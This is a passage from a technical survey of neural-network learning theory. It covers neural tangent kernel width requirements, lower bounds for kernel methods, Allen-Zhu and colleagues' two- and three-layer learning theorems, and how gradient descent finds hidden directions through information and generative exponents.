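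Such labels are unusual in real data, as Marreddy and Liu (2026) confirmed on image classification in *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime*. In their networks, the squared component of the labels along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ is roughly proportional to λ², except for the few largest eigenvalues. They prove this scaling for two close inputs whose labels differ by at most a constant times the distance between the inputs. They then use all the eigenvalues to estimate the training loss. For a five-layer convolutional network, this estimate closely follows the real training curve, whereas the estimate from the smallest eigenvalue alone stays nearly flat. The result explains the speed of training but still assumes a sufficiently wide network.

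### How wide is wide enough

Later work has lowered the width requirement considerably. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) recounts two of the main improvements. For the squared loss, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi showed that the square root of the number of weights need only exceed the number of examples. With 1,000 examples in 1,000 dimensions, this requires about 1,000 neurons, ignoring constants, whereas N⁶ alone is 10^18. For the logistic loss, Ji and Telgarsky needed a width that grows only as a power of a logarithm.

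Working out all the constants still gives enormous bounds. *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (Zhu, 2026) gives a complete convergence proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The theorem covers two-layer networks with smooth, bounded activations, such as tanh, under gradient flow. The neurons start in identical pairs with output weights +1 and −1, so the initial output is exactly zero.

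The required width is of order N⁴/λ0⁴. The exponent of N is lower than in Du and colleagues' theorem because a smooth activation changes gradually, which lets the proof bound every entry of the kernel matrix at once instead of the sum of all N² entries. The required width is still at least 2.5 × 10^15 neurons for 16 examples in 8 dimensions.

Nearly all of this width serves to keep the kernel from drifting during training. About 2 × 10^8 neurons are enough to bring the starting kernel close to its infinite-width limit. In numerical tests, Zhu also found that a sharper variance estimate reduces the width needed for this step by a factor of 36 to 121. That would barely change the total, because the drift condition dominates.

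Most of these proofs treat gradient descent without sampling noise. Oberweis and Cayci (2025), in *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics in the Lazy Training Regime*, extended the argument to a noisy continuous-time model of SGD. They proved that the expected excess loss falls exponentially while the weights remain near their initial values. If the network's output has a large enough scaling factor, the weights stay there forever with high probability.

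The logistic loss approaches zero only if the network's outputs grow without limit, so the weights of a fixed network must move arbitrarily far from initialization. Proofs that keep the weights near initialization therefore need ever wider networks to reach ever smaller losses. In *When Does Gradient Descent with Logistic Loss Find Interpolating Two-Layer Networks?*, Chatterji, Long and Bartlett (2021) avoided this by using a near-initialization analysis only for the first step. Their data form four tight clusters, two per class, and their activation is a slightly smoothed ReLU. They prove that one step from random weights makes the loss very small, and that gradient descent then drives it to zero at a rate of 1/t. The width needs to grow only as a power of the logarithm of the number of examples and the dimension.

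### What a fixed kernel cannot learn

Since the features stay fixed, near-initialization proofs can cover only functions that those features already capture. Low-degree polynomials are the standard example. Yehudai and Shamir prove that SGD on a wide two-layer network with a suitable smooth activation does nearly as well as the best polynomial of degree k with bounded coefficients, for any distribution of inputs of length at most 1. The same approach also covers some smaller target networks. The width in their theorem is polynomial in the input dimension d for fixed k, but it exceeds 10^100 neurons even for degree 2 in ten dimensions.

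Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, proved that the large number of examples is also necessary. Their lower bound assumes inputs uniform on a sphere of radius √d and applies to every kernel that depends only on the angle between two inputs, including the tangent kernels of fully connected networks of any depth with Gaussian starting weights. With noticeably fewer than d^k examples, no such kernel method does better than the best polynomial of degree k − 1. The function x_1³ − 3x_1, for instance, is almost uncorrelated with every quadratic, so a kernel method needs nearly d³ examples to do better than a constant prediction. For d = 100 that is about a million examples, although the function depends on a single coordinate.

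A counting argument explains most of this. When d = 100, the purely cubic functions on the sphere form a space of 171,600 dimensions. A kernel predictor trained on N examples is a combination of the N functions K(x_i, x), so it lies in a space of at most N dimensions. Neither the inputs nor the kernel has a preferred direction, so on average this space captures at most a fraction N/171,600 of any cubic target, which is less than 6% for 10,000 examples. A network could avoid the problem by turning its neurons towards the first coordinate, but here the neurons barely turn. The argument depends on the inputs being spread evenly in all directions. Ghorbani and colleagues suggest that for inputs near a low-dimensional subspace, the dimension of the subspace may matter instead of d.

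Even with unlimited data, a linearized network with noticeably fewer than d² neurons fits no better than a quadratic polynomial. If the target is one ReLU neuron with a weight vector of length 1, the best quadratic leaves about 3% of the label variance unexplained. Gradient descent on a single neuron recovers this target exactly, by the earlier angle formula.

Yehudai and Shamir prove a stronger lower bound for a ReLU neuron with large weights and a bias. The inputs are Gaussian, and the predictor is a weighted sum of r random features, which can be the frozen-pattern features above. If the predictor's expected squared error is at most 1/50, then r times the largest weight in the sum must be exponential in d.

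The proof adds up about 6d² ReLU neurons with the same direction but different biases, which produces a zigzag wave along that direction. When the direction is random, the wave has exponentially small correlation with any fixed function. Fitting it with the features therefore takes exponentially many terms or exponentially large weights. Without either, the features must fail to fit at least one of the neurons in the sum.

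The target's weight vector has length d³, so for d = 100 the neuron's input has a standard deviation of a million, while the permitted squared error is 0.02. With a weight vector of length d, the theorem excludes only errors below about 1/(50d²). It therefore rules out very accurate approximation by fixed features, but not a rough fit.

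## Learning smaller target networks from any inputs

Proofs that keep the weights near their starting values can cover more than clusters and low-degree polynomials. Allen-Zhu and colleagues proved that a wide two-layer ReLU network can learn smaller two-layer networks with smooth activations, whatever the distribution of the inputs. They also proved a three-layer version that needs a heavily modified training algorithm but, unlike the two-layer result, does not reduce training to fitting fixed features.

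### The two-layer theorem

The inputs have length 1 and a last coordinate of ½. This costs nothing, because one can rescale any bounded input and append coordinates to it, and the constant coordinate then serves as a bias. The target has k outputs, and output r is

f*_r(x) = Σ_i a*_(r,i) φ_i(w*_(1,i)·x) (w*_(2,i)·x), for i from 1 to p.

The vectors w* have length 1, the coefficients a* are at most 1 in absolute value, and each φ_i is a smooth function with a power series. Each term multiplies a smooth function of the input's component along one direction by a linear function of its component along another. If w*_(2,i) selects the last coordinate, the linear factor is always ½, and the target is an ordinary two-layer network with p neurons.

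SGD trains only the hidden weights of a network with m ReLU neurons, using one example per step. The output weights and biases keep their random values. The loss must be convex in the network's outputs and have bounded slope, as cross-entropy does. If m exceeds a certain polynomial in 1/ε and the complexity of the φ_i, then about

T = C²k³p²/ε²

steps bring the test loss, averaged over the steps of training, to at most OPT + ε. Here C measures how complicated the φ_i are. The formula leaves out constants and powers of log m.

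Doubling p or halving ε therefore quadruples the number of steps, and doubling the number of outputs multiplies it by eight. Each step uses one example, so T fresh examples are enough.

### The complexity measure

Write φ as its Taylor series, φ(z) = Σ_i c_i z^i. The measure in the step count is

C(φ) = C* Σ_i (i + 1)^1.75 |c_i|,

where C* is a large constant such as 10^4. For φ(z) = z³ the only nonzero coefficient is c_3 = 1, so C = 10^4 × 4^1.75, or about 113,000. The theorem also requires ε to be below 1/(pkC), which is about 0.000009 for one cubic neuron and one output. At that ε, the formula gives T = C⁴, or about 1.6 × 10^20 steps. The theorem is informative about how the cost grows, and much less so about how large it is.

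A second measure controls the width:

C_ε(φ) = Σ_i ((C*)^i + (C* √(log(1/ε)/i))^i) |c_i|.

For z³ and ε = 10^−6, C_ε is about 10^13. For sin z, e^z and low-degree polynomials, C is a constant and C_ε grows more slowly than 1/ε. For tanh and the sigmoid, C_ε grows as a power of 1/ε.

Both measures rise quickly with the size of the target's weights. Replacing z³ by (2z)³ multiplies C by 8 and the step count by 64. For some activations the growth is exponential. Some of this growth is unavoidable, because a sigmoid with very large weights is nearly a step function, and learning step functions agnostically to small error is computationally hard under a standard assumption.

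The step count T depends on the input dimension d only through the complexity C of the target function. For example, the function u_1³ − 3u_1, with u on a sphere of radius √d, becomes d^(3/2) x_1³ − 3d^(1/2) x_1 in terms of the rescaled input x = u/√d, which has length 1. Its complexity C grows like d^(3/2), so T grows like d³. This is consistent with the lower bound of Ghorbani and colleagues, which is nearly d³ examples for this function.

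### How random neurons add up to a target

As long as neuron i keeps its on/off pattern, changing its weights by a vector v adds a_i (v·x) to the output on inputs where the neuron is on and nothing on inputs where it is off. The linear factor in the target class comes from v·x, and the smooth factor comes from averaging over many neurons that switch on at random places.

The case φ(z) = z³ shows how. Let g be a neuron's starting weight vector and b its starting bias, both multiplied by √m so that their entries are standard Gaussian. Let each neuron move along w*_2 by an amount proportional to a_i h(g·w*_1), where

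h(z) = −7.09 (z³ − 3z).

The factor a_i makes the contributions add up instead of cancelling. For any x of length 1, the average of h(g·w*_1) over all neurons, counting neurons that are off at x as zero, is exactly (w*_1·x)³. With the right constant in front, the total change in the output is the target, (w*_1·x)³ (w*_2·x).

The polynomial z³ − 3z is the third Hermite polynomial. There is one Hermite polynomial for each degree, and they are uncorrelated with each other when z is Gaussian. Allen-Zhu and colleagues use the Hermite polynomial of degree i to build z^i, then add these powers, weighted by the Taylor coefficients. For even powers, h must also depend on the bias b.

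A real network has m neurons, so its output only approximates the average. The error depends on the largest value of h, which C_ε bounds, so C_ε appears in the width. The total distance the weights must move depends on the root mean square of h, which C bounds very loosely. For the cubic, the root mean square is about 17, while the bound is 113,000. Using the true value would cut the step count by a factor of about 40 million.

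### Why the width cancels

The construction proves that a good network exists close to the random start, but SGD has to find one without knowing the target. The frozen on/off patterns again make the loss convex in the hidden weights, and the good weights stay close to every point on the training path. The negative gradient therefore has a component towards the good weights until the loss is within ε of OPT.

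A standard result for convex losses says that SGD needs about D²G²/ε² steps, where D is the distance from the start to the good weights and G is the length of a typical gradient. In this network, up to logarithms,

D² = k²p²C²/(s²m) and G² = s²km,

where s is the scale of the random output weights, which the theorem sets to roughly ε. In a network 100 times as wide, each neuron has to move only a hundredth as far, so D² falls by a factor of 100. G² rises by the same factor because 100 times as many neurons contribute to it. The product is k³p²C² at every width.

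The remaining dependence on the width m is logarithmic and comes from bounds on the most extreme neurons. The largest of m Gaussian output weights is about √(2 ln m) times the typical one, which is 5.3 for a million neurons and 7.4 for a trillion. Squaring the width multiplies this factor by only √2.

The width m must still be enormous, because the proof works only if the frozen patterns stay accurate for all T steps. For the cubic neuron, the proof's error terms are small only if m exceeds 10^100.

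Generalization also follows from the small, evenly spread movement. Rademacher complexity measures how well a set of functions can match random ±1 labels on N inputs, and a low value guarantees that training and test loss are close. Here it is at most about

s m τ/√N,

where τ is the furthest that any one neuron moves. Since τ shrinks like 1/m, the width cancels again. If SGD reuses a fixed set of examples, the published proof needs a number of them proportional to 1/ε⁴. Allen-Zhu and colleagues mention a longer argument that brings this down to 1/ε².

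The theorem is consistent with networks memorizing random labels. No function in the target class predicts such labels well, so OPT is high and the OPT + ε guarantee is weak.

### Three layers and the second-order approximation

The two-layer target class allows only one nonlinear factor in each product. The three-layer class has the form

f*(x) = Σ_i a*_i Φ_i(u_i(x)) · s_i(x), for i from 1 to p_1,

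where u_i and s_i are each weighted sums of p_2 smooth neurons. Both factors can now be nonlinear, and one of them passes through a second nonlinear function Φ_i. An example is cos(100 w*_1·x) · e^(100 w*_2·x). Three-layer networks learn it at a cost polynomial in 1/ε, and Allen-Zhu and colleagues did not know how to do so with two layers.

The guarantee is looser, at (1 + γ)OPT + ε with γ at most ¼, and holds with probability at least 0.99. The number of examples again grows only with the logarithm of the width, but the number of steps now grows polynomially with the width. The theorem measures the outer activation's complexity on a range set by the inner activation's complexity. With an inner z³, an outer z² and ε = 10^−6, this nested complexity is about 10^35.

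The new part of the proof is a different approximation of the network. Let W_0 and V_0 be the random starting weights of the two hidden layers and W and V the changes during training. With the on/off patterns fixed, the output depends on the product (V_0 + V)(W_0 + W), which has four parts:

- V_0W_0 never changes.
- V_0W and VW_0 are linear in the changes, and the neural tangent kernel keeps only these.
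- VW multiplies the changes in the two layers together, and the kernel approximation drops it.

Allen-Zhu and colleagues keep VW and make the linear parts cancel. For each first-layer neuron, they multiply the changes to its incoming and outgoing weights by the same random sign. The sign appears twice in VW, so it has no effect there, and once in each linear part, so those parts average to zero.

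Training both layers makes the loss non-convex. The simplest analogue is the loss ½(1 − vw)², with one number per layer. At v = w = 0 the gradient is zero and the loss is 0.5. Setting both numbers to 0.1 lowers the loss to 0.490, while setting one to 0.1 and the other to −0.1 raises it to 0.510. So v = w = 0 is a saddle point, and training can escape it only by changing both layers together.

The central lemma shows that if the objective is noticeably above (1 + γ)OPT, then either some joint change of both layers lowers it, as in the example, or shrinking the whole network slightly does. A known theorem on noisy SGD then guarantees that training escapes every saddle and ends at a nearly optimal point.

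The network also moves further during training than in the two-layer proof. Up to m^0.999 of the m neurons in the second hidden layer may switch on or off. Each contributes about 1/√m to the output, so together the switches can change it by about m^0.499, which is nearly 1,000 for a million neurons. The proof has to follow the activation patterns as they change, because replacing the trained network's patterns with the original ones would make its output meaningless.

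This result goes beyond the tangent kernel, but Allen-Zhu and Li (2019) acknowledge in *What Can ResNet Learn Efficiently, Going Beyond Kernels?* that recursive kernels, which apply a kernel formula repeatedly, can more or less learn the same class. The theorem therefore proves that gradient training can use the interaction between layers, but leaves open whether it gains anything over a well-chosen kernel. Later proofs established such gains, several of them for Gaussian inputs. Allen-Zhu and Li also used the proof tools for recurrent networks.

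### What the three-layer algorithm adds to gradient descent

- Gaussian noise on the weights and in the updates. The second derivative of a ReLU is zero everywhere except at its kink, where it is infinite, so arguments about curvature fail. Averaging over random shifts of the weights makes the loss smooth.
- Random signs on the weight changes, which resemble dropout, a common method that switches neurons off at random during training. Without them the proof still works, but the number of examples grows at least like m^(3/2).
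- An explicit regularizer, which adds the sum of the squared changes V and the sum over first-layer neurons of |w_j|⁴ to the loss. The fourth power favours spreading changes out. One neuron that moves by 1 and 100 neurons that each move by 0.1 have the same sum of squares, but their sums of fourth powers are 1 and 0.01.
- Gradual shrinking. After each round of SGD, the algorithm scales the network's output down slightly. Allen-Zhu and colleagues explain that training easily adds information to a network but struggles to remove false information.
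- A final selection step. The algorithm draws about 1/ε² random noise matrices, adds each to the trained weights, and keeps the version with the lowest training loss.

Allen-Zhu and colleagues believe that practical training needs neither the noise nor the random signs. They also trained three-layer networks with the regularizer and with ordinary weight decay. The test errors were about the same, and the weights were spread across neurons to a similar degree.

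The test used a synthetic problem that is tiny by current standards. The inputs were random vectors of length 1 in four dimensions, and the labels came from

(sin 3x_1 + sin 3x_2 + sin 3x_3 − 2)² · cos 7x_4.

This function fits the three-layer class, with Φ(z) = (z − 2)² and a cosine as the second factor. Allen-Zhu and colleagues tuned learning rates and weight decay separately for each method and found that three-layer networks with trained hidden layers beat two-layer networks and the tangent-kernel versions of both. They chose the constant 7 to make the contrast between two and three layers as clear as possible, so the experiment illustrates the theorem but does not show how often such targets occur.

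### Which limits later work removed

Allen-Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems do not cover targets with ReLU activations, that their three-layer algorithm needs an explicit regularizer, and that their proofs do not extend beyond three layers.

The first limit is partly fundamental. A ReLU has no Taylor series at its kink. Smooth functions can approximate it to within ε, but the ones that Allen-Zhu and colleagues consider have complexity exponential in 1/ε. *Agnostic Learning of a Single Neuron with Gradient Descent* (2020) describes a 2017 method for learning a single ReLU on the unit sphere that also scales exponentially with 1/ε.

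Learning from arbitrary inputs in polynomial time is probably impossible. *Robustly Learning a Single Neuron via Sharpness* (2023) cites a proof that, under cryptographic assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm always gets within a constant factor of OPT for one ReLU neuron, even on bounded inputs. A constant factor is achievable under mild conditions on the inputs. But *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces and ReLU Regression* (2023) rules out the stronger guarantee OPT + ε, even for Gaussian inputs, for any algorithm whose running time is polynomial in both the dimension and 1/ε.

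These results do not rule out algorithms for easier versions of the problem. The algorithm in *Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time* (2026), like Zheng's, handles positive output weights, but only for Gaussian inputs.

Allen-Zhu and Li soon removed the second limit for a narrower class of targets. Their ResNet paper trains a three-layer residual network, in which the first hidden layer also feeds the output directly, using plain SGD without a regularizer and allowing any input distribution. The targets have the form F(x) + αG(F(x)), a simple function plus a small correction built from it. The squared error has a floor of order α⁴. With α = 0.1 and all constants set to 1, the floor is 0.0001, while a network that learns only F has an error of 0.01.

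Depth is no longer a strict limit either, but each extension gives something up:

- Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Backward Feature Correction*, train all layers of deeper networks together and remove the error floor. They use the activation z², assume particular input distributions such as Gaussians, and require each further layer of the target to contribute much less than the one before.
- Daniely (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models*, allows arbitrarily deep targets, but trains layer by layer and needs labels for the intermediate concepts as well as the final one.
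- *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* (2026) covers deep ReLU networks trained by gradient descent and matches the best error rates of kernel methods, but does not go beyond what kernels can learn.

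## How two-layer networks find the directions that matter

A kernel method needs nearly d³ examples to learn x_1³ − 3x_1 from d-dimensional inputs, but a network whose hidden neurons can align with the first coordinate needs far fewer. The size of the reduction depends on the shape of the target function and on how gradient descent uses the examples. Most of the theorems assume standard Gaussian inputs, and many assume that the two layers are trained one after the other.

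### Targets with a few hidden directions

A single-index target has the form f*(x) = g(θ·x), where θ is an unknown unit vector and the link function g takes a single number. A multi-index target depends on x only through its projections onto r hidden directions, with r much smaller than the input dimension d. Examples are polynomials in a few variables, small teacher networks, and the sign of the product of two hidden coordinates. Once the directions are known, fitting the target is a problem in only r dimensions, so most of the difficulty lies in finding the directions.

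Hermite polynomials show how high that cost is. The first four, scaled to have mean square 1, are

h_0 = 1, h_1 = z, h_2 = (z² − 1)/√2, h_3 = (z³ − 3z)/√6.

Any link function with finite variance is a sum Σ u_k h_k(z), with coefficients u_k = E[g(z)h_k(z)] for a standard Gaussian z. If w and θ are unit vectors with overlap m = w·θ, then

E[h_j(w·x) h_k(θ·x)] = m^k if j = k, and 0 otherwise.

The information exponent is the smallest k ≥ 1 for which u_k is not zero. It is 1 for the ReLU and for z³, 2 for z² and |z|, and 3 for z³ − 3z. A small change to the link function can change the exponent. For example, z³ contains the linear part 3z, and subtracting it raises the exponent from 1 to 3.

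### Why the search is slow

Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, analysed one neuron with weight vector w and the same activation g as the target. They used one-pass SGD, which takes a fresh example at every step, and rescaled w to length 1 after each step. By the Hermite identity, the expected squared error depends only on the overlap m:

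E[(g(w·x) − g(θ·x))²] = 2 Σ_j u_j²(1 − m^j).

A random initial w usually has a small overlap with any fixed direction. The squared overlaps of w with any d orthogonal directions add up to 1, so by symmetry each averages 1/d. The typical overlap is therefore d^(−1/2) in size, or 0.032 for d = 1,000.

Near m = 0 the lowest-degree term dominates, and the loss falls with m at a rate of 2k u_k² m^(k−1). For h_1 this rate is 2 at every overlap. For h_3 it is 6m², which is 0.006 at the start and 1.5 once the overlap reaches ½. With step size δ/d, the overlap roughly follows

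m_(t+1) = m_t + (δ/d) c m_t^(k−1)

for a constant c. Starting from d^(−1/2), it reaches a constant size after about d/δ steps for k = 1, (d log d)/δ steps for k = 2, and d^(k/2)/δ steps for k ≥ 3. For k = 3 and d = 1,000, more than half of the search goes on raising the overlap from 0.032 to 0.063.

Noise limits the step size. Each example's gradient has a random part along θ, and over T steps these parts add up to about δ√T/d. This sum stays below the starting overlap only if δ is at most about √(d/T). Substituting this into T = d^(k/2)/δ gives T = d^(k−1).

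Ben Arous and colleagues prove that, up to logarithmic factors, one-pass SGD needs about

- d examples for k = 1,
- d log d examples for k = 2,
- d^(k−1) examples for k ≥ 3.

The matching lower bound for k ≥ 3 assumes step sizes within the noise limit. If δ can be any constant, the argument rules out only sample sizes below about d^(k/2). For odd k, the neuron must also start with a positive overlap, which happens half the time.

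Learning the third Hermite polynomial in 1,000 dimensions therefore takes about 10^6 examples with gradient descent, compared with about 10^9 with a kernel method. Gradient descent uses nearly all of its examples in the search, since about d more are enough once the overlap reaches a constant size. Ben Arous and colleagues simulated this for z³ − 3z with d = 3,000. The search used most of the 90 million examples when training started at random, whereas training that started with an overlap of 0.5 converged within 1.5 million.

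These results assume that the neuron already has the right activation. With a different activation σ, the loss depends on the products of the Hermite coefficients of g and σ at each degree, including their signs. Suppose the degree-2 product is positive, the degree-4 product is negative and equally large, and the rest are zero. The loss is then lowest at overlap m = 0.71, so the neuron stops 45° away from θ. If the lowest-degree product is negative, the neuron never gets far from overlap zero. To handle an unknown link function, many proofs use layerwise training of a network with many different neurons. The hidden layer trains until some neurons align with θ, and the output layer then fits g.

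### One large gradient step

The simplest layerwise method takes a single large step on the hidden layer. If the output weights start small, the network's output is close to zero, and the step changes neuron i by a multiple of

(1/n) Σ y σ′(w_i·x) x,

summed over a batch of n examples. On average, the degree-k part of the target contributes a multiple of m_i^(k−1) θ to this vector, where m_i is the neuron's starting overlap. Its length is about d^(−(k−1)/2). The random error of the average has length about √(d/n), so the signal stands out once n exceeds about d^k.

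Dandi, Krzakala and colleagues (2023) prove in *How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time* that these batch sizes are sufficient and necessary. A single step on h_3 therefore needs d³ examples, no fewer than a kernel method needs. The advantage of the single step is speed, because many machines can compute the average gradient in parallel, whereas one-pass SGD has to process examples in order.

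With a batch of about d examples, a single gradient step can find only one direction, even if the target depends on several, because it detects only the linear part of the target. That part pushes every neuron along the same vector, E[yx]. With about d² examples, the step also detects the quadratic part, which moves each neuron by a matrix times its random starting weights, so different neurons turn towards different hidden directions.

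The early gradients can reveal useful directions for other inputs too. Shi, Wei and Liang (2023), in *Provable Guarantees for Neural Networks via Gradient Feature Learning*, allow essentially any input distribution. They consider the vectors

G(w, b) = E[y x · 1[w·x > b]],

which are what the first gradient step adds to a ReLU neuron with weights w and threshold b, up to scale. A direction counts as a gradient feature if enough random neurons have a G that is large and points close to it. Shi and colleagues prove that gradient descent does nearly as well as the best network built from these features. They train both layers throughout, with a fresh batch at each step. The guarantee is useful only if such a network has low loss, which has to be checked for each problem. They did this for mixtures of Gaussians, parities and multi-index targets, among others.

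### Staircases

Several gradient steps, each on a fresh batch of about d examples, can find several directions if the target links them. In the target z_1 + z_1z_2, for example, z_1 and z_2 are the components of x along two hidden directions. The first step finds the z_1 direction because z_1 is the linear part. It does not find the z_2 direction because z_1z_2 has no correlation with z_2 alone. Once a neuron's weights have a component along the first direction, its gradient along the second contains the average of z_1z_2² σ′(w·x), which is no longer zero because σ′(w·x) now varies with z_1. The second step can therefore find the z_2 direction.

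With the target z_1 + z_2z_3, by contrast, the network finds one direction and then gets stuck, because knowing z_1 gives no information about z_2z_3. Dandi and colleagues compared this target with z_1 + z_1z_2 in 256 dimensions after one step on the hidden layer. The test error fell far below that of random features for z_1 + z_1z_2, but there was no improvement for z_1 + z_2z_3. The hidden layer had found only z_1 when learning z_1 + z_1z_2, but given z_1 the remaining term is linear in z_2, and random features can fit linear functions.

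A target satisfies the staircase condition if the learner can find its directions in stages, with the target depending linearly on the new directions at each stage, given those already found. The leap of a target is the highest degree that any stage requires, so staircase targets have leap 1. For instance, x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 has leap 1, x_1 + x_1x_2x_3 has leap 2, and x_1x_2x_3 alone has leap 3. Dandi and colleagues prove that a fixed number of steps with about d examples each is enough for leap-1 targets. No fixed number of such steps is enough to find directions that can't be found through these linear stages. The theorems assume Gaussian inputs and keep the output weights fixed while the hidden layer trains.

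A sparse parity is a product of a few of the d bits. It has no staircase, so its leap equals the number of bits in the product. For two bits, Telgarsky (2022), in *Feature selection with gradient descent on two-layer networks in low-rotation regimes*, recounts that every kernel method needs about d²/ε examples to reach test error ε, while d/ε examples can be enough for a ReLU network. For d = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, that is about 100 million examples for a kernel method and 100,000 for the network.

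It has been hard to prove that a training method achieves this saving. Telgarsky proves that ordinary SGD on both layers, with width about d², needs d²/ε examples, as many as the best kernel method. His proof for d/ε examples uses gradient flow, hidden weights that can change length but not direction, and a width of about d^d, which is about 10^26 when d = 20. Parities over many bits are harder still, and gradient methods cannot learn them efficiently.

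### What gradients reveal about the labels

To prove that no gradient method can do better, theorists need a model that covers many algorithms at once. In the statistical query model, the learner chooses a function φ and receives the average E[φ(x, y)] to within a tolerance τ, without seeing individual examples. In a correlational query, the label may only multiply a function of the input, as in E[φ(x) y].

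Gradients of the squared loss are of the correlational kind, because

∇_w E[½(f(x) − y)²] = E[f(x)∇_w f(x)] − E[y ∇_w f(x)],

and the first average does not involve the label. An average over n examples has an error of about 1/√n, so by convention theorists translate tolerance into sample size by setting τ = 1/√n.

For information exponent k, a learner limited to correlational queries needs about d^(k/2) examples, or else exponentially many queries. Two random directions θ and θ′ have overlap about d^(−1/2), so by the Hermite identity, two targets with these directions and the same link function have correlation about d^(−k/2). With fewer examples, the query answers are too noisy to tell most candidate directions apart. For k = 3 and d = 1,000, the bound is about 32,000 examples. A modified SGD that smooths the loss matches this bound, whereas one-pass SGD needs a million examples.

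General statistical queries can do much better because they can transform the label first. Suppose y = z³ − 3z. The average of yz is zero, but the average of y³z is 324, so cubing the labels lowers the information exponent from 3 to 1. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024) defines the generative exponent k* as the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the label can produce.

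Equivalently, k* is the lowest degree at which E[h_k(z) | y], the average of h_k(z) among inputs with the same label, is not always zero. If y = z³ − 3z is large, z must be large and positive, so the average of z depends on the label and k* = 1. If y = z², then z is equally likely to be √y or −√y, so its average is zero for every label. The average of z² does depend on the label, so k* = 2.

For polynomial link functions, k* is 2 if the polynomial is even and 1 otherwise, whatever the degree. The function z²e^(−z²) has k* = 4. Transforming the labels can also make it possible to learn targets that correlational queries cannot detect. If y = zξ, where ξ is independent Gaussian noise, the average label is zero for every input, but the average squared label is proportional to z², so k* = 2.

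Damian and colleagues prove that any learner using polynomially many statistical queries needs about d^(k*/2) examples, and they prove the same bound for tests based on low-degree polynomials. They also give an efficient algorithm that matches this bound. It transforms the labels, builds a matrix from Hermite polynomials of the inputs, and uses the matrix's leading eigenvector as a first estimate of θ.

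Exhaustive search over directions needs only about d examples, but efficient algorithms appear to need more when k* is above 2. The evidence for this isn't a proof, since some algorithms fall outside both models. For certain noise-free targets with a periodic link function, lattice-based methods succeed with fewer examples than the statistical-query bound.

### Using each example twice

Ordinary gradient descent can transform the labels without any change to the loss, if it uses the same examples more than once. Take one neuron that starts at w = 0 and makes two steps of size η on the same example, counting only the part of the gradient that contains the label. After the first step,

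w = ησ′(0) y x.

The neuron's input at x is now w·x = ησ′(0)|x|² y. Since |x|² is about d, a step size of order 1/d makes this a constant multiple of the label, say cy. The second step then adds

η y σ′(cy) x,

in which the label passes through a nonlinear function. Expanding σ′ produces y², y³ and higher powers. A fresh example x′ would have no such effect, because x·x′ is only about √d in size, or 32 for d = 1,000 instead of about 1,000. The lower bound for correlational queries does not apply here, because it treats every gradient as an average over the whole distribution plus some error.

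Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024) used this observation to prove a learning theorem in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit*. For any polynomial link function, some power of the label lowers the information exponent to 2 or less, and two steps on the same example can produce that power. The number of examples their algorithm needs to learn the target is then d times a power of log d. For other link functions, it needs about d^(k*−1) examples when k* is 3 or more.

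The table gives the counts for d = 1,000, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. Reusing examples helps greatly for z³ − 3z, but not for z²e^(−z²), where no transformation lowers the exponent.

| | General form | z³ − 3z (k = 3, k* = 1) | z²e^(−z²) (k = k* = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-pass SGD | d^(k−1) | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 |
| Lower bound, correlational queries | d^(k/2) | 32,000 | 1,000,000 |
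| SGD with reused examples | d^(k*−1), at least d | 1,000 | 1,000,000,000 |
| Lower bound, statistical queries | d^(k*/2), at least d | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

Unlike ordinary SGD, the algorithm trains the layers one after the other, takes exactly two steps per example in the first phase, and partly undoes each pair of steps to control the noise. The activations are random polynomials that differ between neurons, with a ReLU part added for non-polynomial targets. The inputs must be Gaussian.

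The effect also appears in simpler training. Lee and colleagues trained an ordinary ReLU network with 1,024 neurons on h_3. After 16,384 gradient steps on one fixed batch, the network reached low test error with a number of examples roughly proportional to d. One-pass SGD with the same step size failed to find the direction even with about d² examples.

### Transforming labels when there are several directions

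*The Generative Leap* (Damian, Lee and Bruna, 2025) extends the generative exponent to multi-index targets. After finding some directions, the learner can treat the input's components along them as part of the label and transform them together with the label. Each stage then has its own exponent, and the largest is the generative leap, k*. About max(d, d^(k*/2)) examples are necessary for low-degree polynomial tests and sufficient for an efficient algorithm.

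This algorithm is a spectral method, so its success does not prove that gradient descent can learn from as few samples. For each pair of different examples, it multiplies Hermite polynomials of the two inputs and weights the product by how similar the labels are. Averaging over all pairs gives a d × d matrix whose leading eigenvectors span the next set of directions. The similarity weights cover all label transformations at once, so the algorithm doesn't need to be given one that works.

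The generative leap is at most 2 for polynomials, for intersections of half-spaces, and for ReLU networks of any depth whose input passes through a few fixed directions, so a number of examples proportional to d is enough. But the constant can be very large, and Damian, Lee and Bruna conjecture that for some targets it grows exponentially with the number of directions.

Parities remain hard. The sign of z_1z_2⋯z_r has a generative leap of r, because its labels take only two values, so any transformation only shifts and rescales them. For a noise-free target, however, almost every linear change of the hidden coordinates reduces the generative leap to 2 or less.

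### Many neurons, learned one at a time

Most of these theorems assume a fixed number of hidden directions. Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, let the number grow with the dimension, up to a small power of d. Their target is

f*(x) = Σ_p a_p σ(v_p·x), for p from 1 to P,

with Gaussian inputs, orthogonal directions v_p, positive weights a_p, and an even activation with information exponent k above 2. They train the whole student network at once by one-pass SGD, without a separate phase for each layer. However, they tie each student neuron's output weight to the squared length of its hidden weights.

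The student can learn every direction from about poly(P) · d^(k−1)/a_min² examples, where poly(P) is a polynomial in P and a_min is the smallest output weight. It needs only about P log P neurons. With a small initialization, the neurons barely affect each other, so each one searches almost independently. Once a neuron aligns with a target direction, that direction's term disappears from the error, and the remaining neurons can find other directions.

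Each direction appears abruptly. For σ = h_4, the squared overlap between a neuron and its target direction follows

m(t)² = 1/(1/m(0)² − 8a_p t)

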